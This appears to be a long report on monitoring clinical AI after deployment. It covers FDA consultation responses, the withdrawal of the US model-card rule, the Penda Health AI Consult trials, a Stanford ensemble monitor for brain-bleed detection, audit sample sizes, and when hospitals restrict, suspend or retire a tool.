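AdvaMed, which represents device companies, argued that existing quality rules already require developers to monitor their products. It warned that duplicate or overly detailed requirements could harm safety and innovation, and it wanted monitoring to depend on a device's risk. This is a reasonable objection to identical rules for every product, because software that tidies an image needs less checking than software that decides which brain scan a radiologist reads first. But the existing rules let each developer decide what to measure, and they have not produced comparable figures for the public or the FDA on how AI devices perform in use.

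The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models, which do not change on their own after sale, may carry less risk and might not need monitoring. This argument is weaker because a locked model can still go wrong if its patients or equipment change, as happened at the breast screening site after the mammography upgrade.

The American Hospital Association wanted developers to do the monitoring, with more frequent checks for riskier devices. It said hospitals often cannot see how a model reaches its conclusions, and that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff to monitor AI. It also asked the FDA to add AI-specific risks to its adverse event reports. The American College of Surgeons likewise wanted vendors, not clinicians, to be responsible.

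The hospitals are right that few of them could run a full monitoring programme alone. Developers would need the hospitals' pathology results, later diagnoses and other records to tell whether an output was correct. A workable rule would probably require developers to calculate and publish each version's performance and pay for the work, and require hospitals to supply outcomes in a standard form. Registries could do much of this work for imaging.

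Babic and colleagues propose that developers report to the FDA every three months on significant changes to their training data or to the conditions in which customers use the product. Developers would also check whether similar patients get similar outputs and whether performance differs between groups. These reports would capture several faults that incident reports miss, but they would not catch everything, since a developer may not know that a hospital has started using its product for different patients. The FDA would also need enough specialists to read the reports.

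Patients who responded to the FDA wanted monitoring to include harms that accuracy figures leave out. Andrea Downing, who leads the patients' rights group the Light Collective, listed extra visits, extra tests, and confusion about why a care plan had changed. Hospitals could count some of these fairly easily. A hospital that records each false alarm could also record whether it led to another scan or appointment, which would give the developer and the regulator a better idea of how a low PPV affects patients.

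## Telling the clinicians who use the system

Developers and regulators can correct a product for every hospital at once, but this may take months. Until then, clinicians have to work around the fault, and they can do that only if someone tells them about it. The main ways of telling them are listed here from the most distant from the clinical decision to the closest:

| Route | Who writes it | When the clinician sees it | What it lets the clinician do |
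|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer and hospital | Before first use | Learn the system's weak spots and practise overriding it |
| Model card or label | Developer | On choosing to open it | Check whether the system suits a type of patient |
| Safety notice | Developer, regulator or hospital | After someone has found a fault | Stop relying on the system for a particular group or task |
| Case-review meeting | Colleagues who choose and present the case | Days or weeks after the event | Recognise a similar case next time |
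| Report on the clinician's own use | The hospital's quality team | At regular intervals | Compare their responses with their colleagues' |
| Reliability signal | Monitoring software | With each output | Look again or ask for a second opinion |

### Training before use

The Royal College of Radiologists wants the training that developers provide to cover the patient groups for which they validated the software, the abnormalities it should detect and the places where it tends to fail. It gives the example of software that cannot detect lung nodules beside the mediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart. A radiologist who knows this can check that area on every scan, but would not know to do so if told only that the software sometimes misses nodules.

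The college also suggests that staff practise on simulated cases, where they can override wrong outputs without risk to a patient. The exercise should include surprising outputs that are right, because otherwise staff could get full marks by overriding everything.

Hospitals can add their own findings to the training. The college advises departments to look for patterns in the software's errors and tell staff about them, train new employees, and update the training when a tool changes significantly. These are recommendations rather than trial results. Their weakness is timing, because a radiographer may not see a patient to whom a finding applies until a year after the course, by which time the developer may have released two new versions.

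### The US rule on model cards

The US requirement for developers of certified health-record software to supply model cards ends on 28 December 2026.

The federal health information technology office, ONC, issued the rule in January 2024, and the rule has applied to predictive tools since January 2025. The software had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the change. These include who developed and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer would maintain it. The developer also had to manage the tool's risks. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a 2021 survey quoted in the Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals said they had certified software.

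In December 2025, the office proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, along with the model-card requirements. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removed only 14 criteria but still dropped the model-card requirements. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review for Congress.

The office's proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. In its final decision, as summarised by Nonalgorithmic, the office said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules.

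Figures on how often clinicians open model cards are hard to find, although health-record software could easily log this. Experience with other optional features suggests the office is right about bedside use. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced an AI assistant in 2024 that gave advice on the current patient when the clinician pressed a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues reported in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. A model card takes longer to read and has no information about the current patient, so clinicians probably open it far less often.

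This is a weak reason for abolishing the cards, though. A large majority of public commenters opposed the change, and some argued that the real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. These teams can check before buying a tool whether the developer tested it on patients like the hospital's own, and can later compare its performance with what the developer promised. Clinicians would benefit from these checks even if they never saw a card. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), which likened the cards to nutrition labels, pointed out that details of the training data can also reveal a risk of biased results.

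The FDA cannot fully replace the requirement, because many predictive tools in health records are not medical devices. Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 items in their contracts and again with every update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends for the contracts. A large hospital group will probably get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is also less likely to have tested the tool itself.

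In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists wants suppliers to provide a model card as part of staff training. A hospital could also put a two- or three-line summary of the card beside the alert, so clinicians would not have to open anything to see which patients the tool is for, how often its alerts are right at that hospital, and what it most often misses.

### Safety notices and case reviews

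A model card records what the developer knew when it released a version. Hospitals learn about faults found after release through developers' safety notices or hazard reports from bodies such as ECRI, and they have to turn these into instructions for staff.

In the college's hypothetical case, a child with a brain haemorrhage waited several hours because the software that reordered the list was not approved for children. A notice that the product "may show reduced performance outside its intended population" would have been accurate but of little use to a radiographer at night. It would have been better to tell staff that the software does not move children's head scans up the list, and that they should phone the duty radiologist if they see anything abnormal.

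A notice also needs an end date or a version number. Without one, staff may keep distrusting the software after the developer has fixed it.

Case-review meetings let staff follow an error from the image and the software's output to what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. The college recommends discussing AI errors at radiology events and learning meetings, which British departments already hold, and at clinical governance meetings. It also wants departments to share what they did to reduce the risk.

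But one memorable case can mislead. Radiologists shown a collapsed lung that the software missed may start to distrust it, even if it caught the other 40 that month. The presenter can prevent this by saying how many the software caught and how many it missed. In their teaching sessions, clinical leaders at Penda showed successes instead, using real visits in which a clinician had received a serious alert, acted on it and improved the patient's care. This built trust in the tool. Clinicians who saw only successes would be poorly prepared for a wrong alert, but Penda also had staff explain the tool's limitations.

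### Coaching at Penda Health

Penda mostly employs clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Its assistant, AI Consult, originally ran only when the clinician pressed a button. In January 2025, Penda replaced it with a version that checks every visit. The new version, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the notes whenever the clinician finishes an important section of the record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician can ignore the yellow bell but has to acknowledge the red pop-up before continuing, though they can still leave the decision unchanged.

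From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics and ran it in shadow mode for the others. Korom and colleagues analysed 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without it.

Penda measured how clinicians responded to the alerts by the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the final check of at least one part of the record was still red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the tool checks again and usually turns yellow or green. For clinicians who weren't shown alerts, shadow mode recorded the ones they would have seen, so Penda could calculate the rate for both groups.

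After a month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts. They had received training at the start but no coaching since. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so they looked into why clinicians did not act on them.

Some of the reasons had nothing to do with trust. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool had slowed down because so many people were using it at once, and clinicians had often moved on by the time a warning appeared. Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Other clinicians wrote their notes late, so a patient might already have gone to collect a medicine when the tool flagged it. Coaches asked these clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Clinicians also reported that the tool called for tests their clinics did not offer, and Penda changed the tool's instructions.

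In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Managers and a respected clinician at each clinic explained the tool and coached colleagues individually. Penda praised clinicians and clinics that used it well. It also sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and showed them which tenth of their peers they ranked in. Many were surprised by their rank.

The left-in-red rate then fell substantially among clinicians with the tool. Over the whole study, the share of their visits that initially triggered a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues concluded that clinicians had learned to avoid problems before the tool flagged them.

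Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That is roughly one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14. The difference between the groups grew after the first month.

The random allocation makes this good evidence that the tool and the coaching together improved what clinicians wrote down. But the study can't show how much the personal reports contributed, because everyone with the tool received them. During the same weeks, the tool also became faster, its alerts improved and clinicians got more practice. Penda could measure the effect of the reports by giving the tool to all its clinicians and personal reports to a random half.

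The physicians judged the care from the notes. If the tool prompted a clinician to record a question they would have asked anyway, the notes would improve without any change in the care. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

The left-in-red rate treats every red alert as correct, so a clinician who rightly rejects bad advice gets a worse score. This did little harm while nearly all the alerts were sound. But if a later version gave worse advice, the same report would push clinicians to follow it. Penda could guard against this by having experts review a sample of each clinician's alerts, then reporting how often the clinician ignored good advice and how often they followed bad advice.

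### What happened to Penda's patients

In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said in a follow-up call that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not have it. The difference could easily be due to chance.

A trial designed mainly to measure patients' outcomes began four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 of them to use AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. An expert panel decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

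| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool. The plausible range was 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

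The adjusted result favours the tool although the simple percentages slightly favour the control group, probably because the two groups drew on the clinics in different proportions. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the simple percentages partly reflect which clinics the patients attended.

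The notes improved again. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But the researchers found no clear difference in whether patients received the right antibiotics or antimalarials, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Officers with the tool classed slightly fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50% compared with 54%).

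Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, argued that many primary care patients would recover with little treatment, so even much better clinical reasoning might change outcomes only slightly (University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*). This is plausible, since treatment failed in only about 2% of cases. The results would also make sense if the tool improved the notes more than the care, and the trial cannot rule that out.

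An average can also hide rare cases in which the tool mattered a great deal. A Penda clinical officer named Njeri credited it with helping her detect signs of a heart defect in an infant, which she said she would have missed "on any other day" (WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*). A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The case shows the advantage of a warning that arrives while the patient is still in the room, though not how often the tool helps.

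### A confidence level for each scan

A team at Stanford University has developed software that gives clinicians a check on an AI's work, whereas AI Consult checks the clinician's. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software works with an AI tool that detects bleeding inside the skull on head scans.

The hospital's main system reads the scan and reports a bleed or no bleed. Five other models, each with a different design, then read the same scan. The monitoring software's score is the percentage of these five models that agree with the main system. Depending on the score, the radiologist can have more, about the same, or less confidence in the result than usual. A low score is a reason to look again or ask a colleague.

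The monitor needs only the main system's answers, so the hospital does not need the developer's training data or source code. The hospital can also track the scores over time, because a rise in disagreements could be a sign of drift.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on nearly 3,000 scans. They weighed the errors that warnings would help to correct against false warnings, which they defined as low scores on scans that the main system had read correctly. When the main system reported a bleed, the benefit substantially outweighed the false warnings, no matter how common bleeding was. When it reported no bleed, warnings gave a modest benefit if bleeding was common, but the false warnings often outweighed the benefit if bleeding was rare.

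Invented numbers show why. Suppose the main system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The monitor warns about half of its errors and also about 5% of its correct results. For every 1,000 scans, the warnings would be:

| | 2% of patients have a bleed | 20% have a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| System reports a bleed: justified warnings | 25 | 20 |
| System reports a bleed: false warnings | 1 | 9 |
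| System reports no bleed: justified warnings | 1 | 10 |
| System reports no bleed: false warnings | 47 | 38 |

In a hospital where 2% of scans show a bleed, a radiologist would have to recheck 48 negative scans to find one missed bleed. That might still be worthwhile if a recheck took 30 seconds, but radiologists who find nothing 47 times may pay little attention to the 48th warning. The hospital could show warnings only when the system reports a bleed, or set a stricter threshold for negative scans.

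The monitor's mistakes tended to involve scans that radiologists also find difficult, such as those with very faint bleeds or features that resemble bleeding. If all five models miss the same faint bleed, the score will be 100%, and the radiologist may look less carefully than they would have without the score. Fang and colleagues also found that the monitor's performance differed by patients' sex, age and race.

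The method is fairly practical to build. The researchers found that four or five extra models worked best and that performance improved little beyond about a quarter of the training data. But each new task needs its own set of expert-labelled scans, which a small hospital may be unable to provide.

The researchers claim that the method can reduce radiologists' mental workload. That claim still needs a test in a working department, because these results show how often a warning would be justified but not what radiologists would do with one.

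### Do clinicians use the information well?

Earlier research gives reason for caution. In a 2023 randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while those from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One of these biased models favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.

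Some clinicians also saw an explanation, a coloured map of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction, which the researchers hoped would expose the bias. Their accuracy with the biased model still fell by 9.1 points, not significantly less than the fall without the explanation. The clinicians were completing an online survey, not treating patients, and the AI tools of the time were much weaker than today's. Even so, the study shows that people can have information about how a model reached its answer and still not notice that the answer is wrong.

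*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 children in an emergency department to two groups. Doctors wrote discharge documents from templates for one group and started from a language model's drafts for the other. They edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts in the analysis. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the patient's record did not support, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

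No error in the final records was serious. But a hospital that measured only edits would see that doctors had an 83% edit rate and might conclude that they were checking the drafts carefully. The doctors were careful about invented facts but much less careful about abbreviations, perhaps because a wrong expansion still reads smoothly. Telling them to "check AI drafts carefully" would probably not have changed this, since most of them were already making corrections. A reminder to check every expanded abbreviation might have helped, and highlighting each one in the draft would be better still.

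The trial compared AI drafts with templates, so it did not test such a reminder. Clinicians in the Penda studies were told about their own behaviour, so the results do not show what would happen if a hospital told clinicians how often the AI is wrong. To test this directly, researchers would give all the clinicians the same system but tell only a random half its error rate and weak spots. They would have to count correct and incorrect overrides separately, because a rise in the total could mean that clinicians were catching more errors or that they were rejecting more good advice.

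### Ignoring a good system and trusting a poor one

A clinician can reject an output that is right or accept one that is wrong. Agweyu and colleagues show the balance between these errors at Penda. Their expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the randomised trial and considered the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

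Outright refusals cannot make up most of those 716 decisions. At least 289 of them must have been partial responses, even if the panel objected to every refusal and every full agreement. Officers may often have fixed one problem in an alert and left another.

At Penda, good red alerts outnumbered bad ones by about 22 to 1, so a general warning to be careful with AI Consult would probably have done harm. This conclusion applies only to the red alerts, because the panel's review does not show how often the tool gave a green tick to a visit that contained a serious mistake.

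A general caution has the same weakness in any system that is usually right. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and that an override always turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. If a caution makes clinicians override 10% more of all outputs, they correct 10 more errors but reject 90 more good answers. In general, if the override rate rises by *d*, the number of wrong decisions changes by

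*d* × (right outputs − wrong outputs).

The caution therefore adds mistakes whenever the system is right more than half the time. It could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong output did at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as might be true of a missed brain haemorrhage. Praising the system leads clinicians to reject fewer right outputs but accept more wrong ones. Neither message can reduce both kinds of mistake, because each changes how readily clinicians accept all outputs, whether right or wrong.

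To reduce both, clinicians need something that helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 outputs come from portable X-ray machines and that these include 60 of the 100 errors. If a warning about portable X-rays alone led to the same 10% rise in overrides for those outputs, clinicians would correct 6 errors and reject 14 good answers. They would still reject more good answers than they corrected errors, but the ratio would be much better than when overrides rise across all outputs, which corrects 10 errors and rejects 90 good answers. If the warning leads them to reread the image instead of rejecting the output, the main drawback is the time this takes.

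Hospitals should also say whether staff ought to doubt an alert, the absence of one, or both. The sepsis alert in Houston was unreliable in both ways. A nurse told only that it was inaccurate might reasonably start to ignore it, yet still feel reassured when it did not appear.

The Houston figures would allow a more useful notice. Sepsis occurred in 3.7% of all emergency visits, in 31% of those with an alert, and in 2.3% of those without one (3,180 of 138,702). Sepsis was about eight times as likely in a visit with an alert as in an average visit, which is a good reason to examine the patient. Without an alert, the risk was still about 1 in 44, compared with 1 in 27 for all visits, so a patient who looked septic needed the same attention whether or not the alert appeared.

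## Changing, restricting or switching off a system after a finding

A warning to staff leaves the faulty system running, so the deploying organisation still has to decide whether to change how it uses the system. It can often act within a day, long before the developer has a correction ready.

### Who can switch it off

The Royal College of Radiologists advises each British department to name one person to be responsible for post-deployment monitoring and to report regularly to the clinical director. A written local protocol should set out how staff will monitor the software and share the results. The college does not specify who may suspend a tool, so each department has to decide.

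American hospitals tend to spread responsibility for evaluating predictive AI across several groups. In the ASTP/ONC survey, reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), hospitals most often named a dedicated AI committee (66%) or department heads (60%) as accountable, and least often IT staff (41%). Yet IT staff are usually the ones who can disable an alert. A nurse who reports a dangerous fault on a Saturday may therefore reach someone who is able to disable the alert but has no authority to do it.

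Some hospitals have no settled procedure. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites interviews at academic medical centres that identified "well-defined", "emerging" and "interpersonal" arrangements for evaluating AI. In an interpersonal arrangement, colleagues who know each other presumably pass findings to one another, and may no longer do so once one of them leaves.

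Some organisations make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model, according to *AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Monnaka, Andrade-Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger group that chooses radiology AI at Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo and also includes administrators. Groups like these are suited to deciding whether to repair or replace a model, but they are too slow for an emergency.

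A sensible rule would let one senior clinician on duty suspend a system immediately, but require the group's agreement to switch it back on. An unnecessary suspension usually causes a day or two of extra work, while the harm from a missed brain haemorrhage may be irreversible. The rule would need an exception for any system that staff cannot safely do without at short notice.

Individual doctors also need someone to contact about problems with clinical AI. The American Medical Association argues that doctors should not be relied on to stop clinical AI from harming patients when much of its development and deployment is beyond their control (Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

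### The options, from mildest to strongest

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Check more cases | The evidence is weak or the cause unknown, and a delay would do little harm | Patients remain exposed to any fault |
| Retrain staff | The output is sound, but staff misread it or use it for the wrong task | People forget, and new staff arrive |
| Change the alert threshold | The system still ranks patients well but flags too many or too few | Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed cases |
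| Narrow the patient group | Most errors occur in one group, or the developer never tested the system on that group | The excluded patients need another safeguard |
| Return to shadow mode | Staff should not rely on the output, but the hospital needs more results from live patients | Clinicians lose any benefit, and someone has to review the results |
| Suspend | A likely fault could cause serious harm before an audit could confirm it | The department must cope without the system at short notice |
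| Retire | Nobody can repair the fault, or even a repaired system would not be worth the effort | The hospital has to find a permanent replacement or do without |

Training staff can be the right response even when a problem looks technical. The São Paulo hospital piloted a tool that alerts emergency doctors to abnormalities on chest X-rays before a radiologist has read them. Its images confused clinicians and radiology technicians who had received no training, and a new threshold or a better model would not have helped them.

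Retraining staff is a poor response when the system itself is at fault. Telling nurses to take a sepsis alert more seriously will not make the alert more accurate, and they may spend more time on false alarms.

### How many cases an audit needs

The college gives the example of software that disagrees with radiologists on 3% of pneumothorax cases in one audit and 8% in a later one. It lets each department decide how many cases to audit, but a rise between small audits is weaker evidence of a real change than the same rise between large ones.

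Suppose each audit covered 200 cases. The software and the radiologists disagreed on 6 in the first audit and 16 in the second, or 22 of 400 (5.5%) overall. A standard test divides the difference between the two rates by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

*z* = (0.08 − 0.03) ÷ √[0.055 × 0.945 × (1/200 + 1/200)] = 0.05 ÷ 0.0228 ≈ 2.2

If the true rate had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time, or just under 5% by an exact method better suited to small counts. With 100 cases in each audit, the same percentages give a *z* of about 1.6, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

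| Cases in each audit | Disagreements | *z* | Probability if nothing had changed | Plausible range for the true change | Chance of detecting a real rise from 3% to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3, then 8 | 1.6 | 12% | 1 point down to 11 points up | 34% |
| 200 | 6, then 16 | 2.2 | 3% | 1 to 9 points up | 59% |
| 400 | 12, then 32 | 3.1 | 0.2% | 2 to 8 points up | 87% |

A pair of 100-case audits would miss a real rise of 11 percentage points about two times in three, so an inconclusive result would not rule one out. The department would need about 325 cases in each audit for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size.

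The calculation assumes the cases are independent. If one patient has five X-rays in a week and the software misreads the same scar each time, the audit records five disagreements from a single cause. Counting only one X-ray per patient avoids this.

A small hospital could take more than a year to collect 325 cases, and it shouldn't wait that long to act. The college's suggested response, a review of the disputed cases and closer monitoring, takes little effort. An expert could reread eight X-rays in under an hour. If the software turned out to have missed a pneumothorax on seven of them, all taken on a machine installed the previous month, the department would have good reason to stop using it with that machine, whatever the value of *z*. If the radiologists had made most of the mistakes, the department should look at their workload instead.

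Suspension requires a comparison of harms. Let *f* be the probability that the system has become dangerous, *H* the harm it would do each week if it had, and *B* the benefit it would bring each week if it were sound. Suspending it is worthwhile when

*f* × *H* > (1 − *f*) × *B*, or *f* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

If a dangerous triage tool would do four times as much harm as a sound one does good, the department should suspend it once the probability of a fault exceeds 20%. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the comparison shows why a hospital need not be 95% certain before it acts. The 12% in the table is the probability of seeing such a rise if nothing had changed. It is not 1 − *f*, the probability that nothing has changed, which also depends on what else staff know, such as whether someone has just updated the software.

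If hospitals automatically suspended a system after every suspicious result, they would sometimes suspend sound ones. A sound system fails a test at the 5% level one time in 20, so over a year of 12 independent checks it would have a 46% chance of failing at least one. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, which would let a department investigate after a weak signal and suspend only after a strong one. For pneumothorax software, the warning threshold could be a disagreement rate of 6%, and the stop threshold could be a confirmed case of a patient being seriously harmed because staff relied on the software.

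*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends that teams set clinically relevant thresholds in advance for when to refine a model. A committee that sets a threshold after seeing the results may be tempted to choose one that an expensive product can meet.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

At the breast screening site where a routine software upgrade tripled the AI tool's flags, staff would have had to deal with almost 500 flags per 1,000 women, instead of about 160. That could have overwhelmed the clinic, but setting a new threshold was enough, so the site did not have to retire the tool.

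Changing the threshold works in such a case if the upgrade has shifted the scores without changing their order. If the upgrade raised every score by about the same amount, the tool would still rank suspicious images above normal ones, and a higher threshold would restore the old flag rate. If the upgrade jumbled the order, a higher threshold would reduce the flags but miss many cancers. A site cannot distinguish these situations by the flag rate alone, so it also needs to test the new threshold on images from women known to have had cancer. According to the college, the recalibrated tool kept a high sensitivity both for cancers found at screening and for those that appeared between screenings.

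In the college's lung-nodule case, an update changed how many nodules the software found and how large it measured them to be. A new threshold would not have solved this problem. The changes in measured size are more worrying than the change in count, because doctors often judge a nodule by whether it has grown. If the old version measured last year's scan and the new version measured this year's, a stable nodule could appear to have grown, or real growth could be missed.

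The department could go back to the old version, if the supplier allows it, while radiologists measure a sample of nodules by hand. If the new version proves more accurate, the department should adopt it and use it to remeasure each patient's earlier scan, so that both measurements come from the same software. It should also look for patients for whom staff changed the follow-up between the update and the audit.

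For the college's hypothetical child with a brain haemorrhage, the remedy was to restrict the software to adults and put every child's head scan at the top of the list. The software worked as intended on adults, so suspending it would have delayed urgent adult scans without helping children. Excluding children without moving their scans up would have changed nothing, because the software was already not prioritising them. The department had been sending adults' and children's scans to the same list, where staff could not easily tell them apart. Moving children's scans to the top protected them even if a radiographer assumed that the software had handled them.

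That solution suits a general hospital, where a few extra scans at the top of the list cause little delay. In a children's hospital, every head scan would go to the top, so none would have priority. Staff there would need to rank the scans by symptoms or have radiographers phone the radiologist about worrying images. The college also recommends this direct contact as a backup, and advises hospitals to have the supplier confirm in writing which patients the software is for.

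Sometimes a system is suitable only for a more modest task. IHI describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would be readmitted to hospital. Its AUROC exceeded the usual standard, but when the oversight committee asked how often its high-risk flags were correct, it found that most were wrong. If only one or two of every ten flagged patients are readmitted, staff soon learn to ignore the flags.

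The model was still reasonably good at ranking patients. A hospital with enough nurses to phone 20 patients a week could use it to choose those 20, since the ranking is better than picking at random, but might reject it as a trigger for urgent alerts. The committee therefore needed to know the PPV at the threshold in use and how many patients staff could help, neither of which can be read from the AUROC.

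### Coping without the system and restoring it

A hospital can suspend a system quickly only if it already knows what staff will do instead. Without a sepsis alert, nurses can return to regular observations and an older scoring method. Without software that reorders scans, the referring doctor can mark urgent cases and phone the radiologist. Doctors who lose an AI scribe can write their own notes, though they may need longer appointments.

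The hardest systems to suspend are those that have replaced staff. If AI has replaced one of two human readers in a screening programme, the programme can't switch the AI off until it has someone to read the images. Managers who count the reader's salary as a saving should also budget for emergency cover. Otherwise the programme may keep using a system it doubts because it has no one to do the work.

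Staff also have to find the cause before they ask for a repair. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends retraining a model only after investigating why its performance changed. In the mammography case, if staff had immediately demanded a retrained model, they would have lost months and left the new threshold untried. The paper also calls for a rollback plan with every update, so that staff can restore the previous version if the new one performs worse.

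*PRIME 2.0* recommends repeating all the tests that preceded the original launch whenever someone refines a model. Even a small correction that helps one group of patients can harm another. For example, a developer that retrains its software to find more collapsed lungs on portable X-rays might increase false alarms on ordinary ones. The hospital can run the corrected version in shadow mode and switch it on once its results are good enough.

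### Systems that hospitals have dropped

Few hospitals publish the numbers that led them to drop an AI system. One of the clearest exceptions is Baptist Health South Florida, whose retired AI navigator is described in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*. The navigator was meant to direct patients to the right kind of care, but fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and 90% of the time it recommended urgent or emergency care to people who had a better option.

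An error rate of 90% would be reason enough to drop a navigator. This one tended to recommend too much urgency, whereas ChatGPT Health recommended too little in about half of the emergencies that researchers gave it. But a patient who follows overcautious advice may lose a day and pay a large bill for an unnecessary visit, which the navigator was meant to prevent. Baptist Health has not said how it judged which option was more suitable, or whether it would have kept the navigator if thousands of patients had used it. Low use may have influenced the decision as much as the bad advice did.

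Other organisations in the same article gave reasons that had little to do with accuracy:

| Organisation | System | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMOL Health, Louisiana | Billing tool | Ended the contract before launch | Installation was far more complex than the supplier had said |
| City of Hope, California | Tool for improving clinical documentation | Replaced it with its own | Data privacy and security |
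| MUSC Health, South Carolina | Tool for handling denials | Chose Epic's version instead | Epic's came out sooner |
| Mahaska Health, Iowa | Separate AI pilots | Stepped away from them | Unproven in clinical work, or likely to duplicate Epic's plans |
| John Muir Health, California | Several AI pilots | Kept them | Suppliers were improving them in response to feedback |

*8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) also describes hospitals dropping tools, such as Renown's AI fall cameras, that patients had ignored or Epic had made redundant. HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) reports that executives are weighing each tool's financial return and whether they still need a separate supplier. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?*, the chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana said that "a promising tool is not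 a good enough reason to start".

The executives in these interviews volunteered their reasons, so the interviews do not show how often hospitals drop a system because it performs badly. An executive might also prefer to blame redundancy than to admit that an alert had been wrong for two years. Still, cost and low use would plausibly decide more cases, because software records its own use and the supplier sends a bill, whereas someone has to gather diagnoses and reread images to discover that a system is inaccurate. Contract renewals also force a decision about money on a fixed date, and hospitals could use that date to require a recent local audit before renewing any clinical AI system.

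John Muir Health's chief medical information officer said that some pilots had brought unexpected results, low adoption or disappointing outcomes, but had also taught the organisation how to introduce AI. That patience is reasonable when a pilot is harmless. If a weak tool could affect treatment, however, a supplier's promise to improve it is not a good reason to let clinicians keep using it. Running the tool in shadow mode, where clinicians don't see its output, would let the supplier keep working on it without exposing patients to its mistakes.

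Buyers can refuse a product more easily than they can withdraw one. Moscow's testing centre kept Celsus Mammography out of clinical use until a new version reached the pass mark. No radiologist depended on it yet, and the developer had a clear target. In São Paulo, the hospital signs a contract for each pilot that sets out its scope and both sides' responsibilities, and shares the results with the company. A hospital could also state in the contract what result the product must achieve to go into full use, which would make a refusal harder to dispute.

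### Hospitals that lack the means to test

A hospital that never tests a system will have nothing to act on. In the 2024 survey, 82% of US hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy, 74% had done so for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored them after launch. The shares were lower for hospitals that had covered all or most of their models, and they varied widely:

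| Hospitals | Accuracy | Bias | Evaluation or monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with predictive AI | 71% | 57% | 58% |
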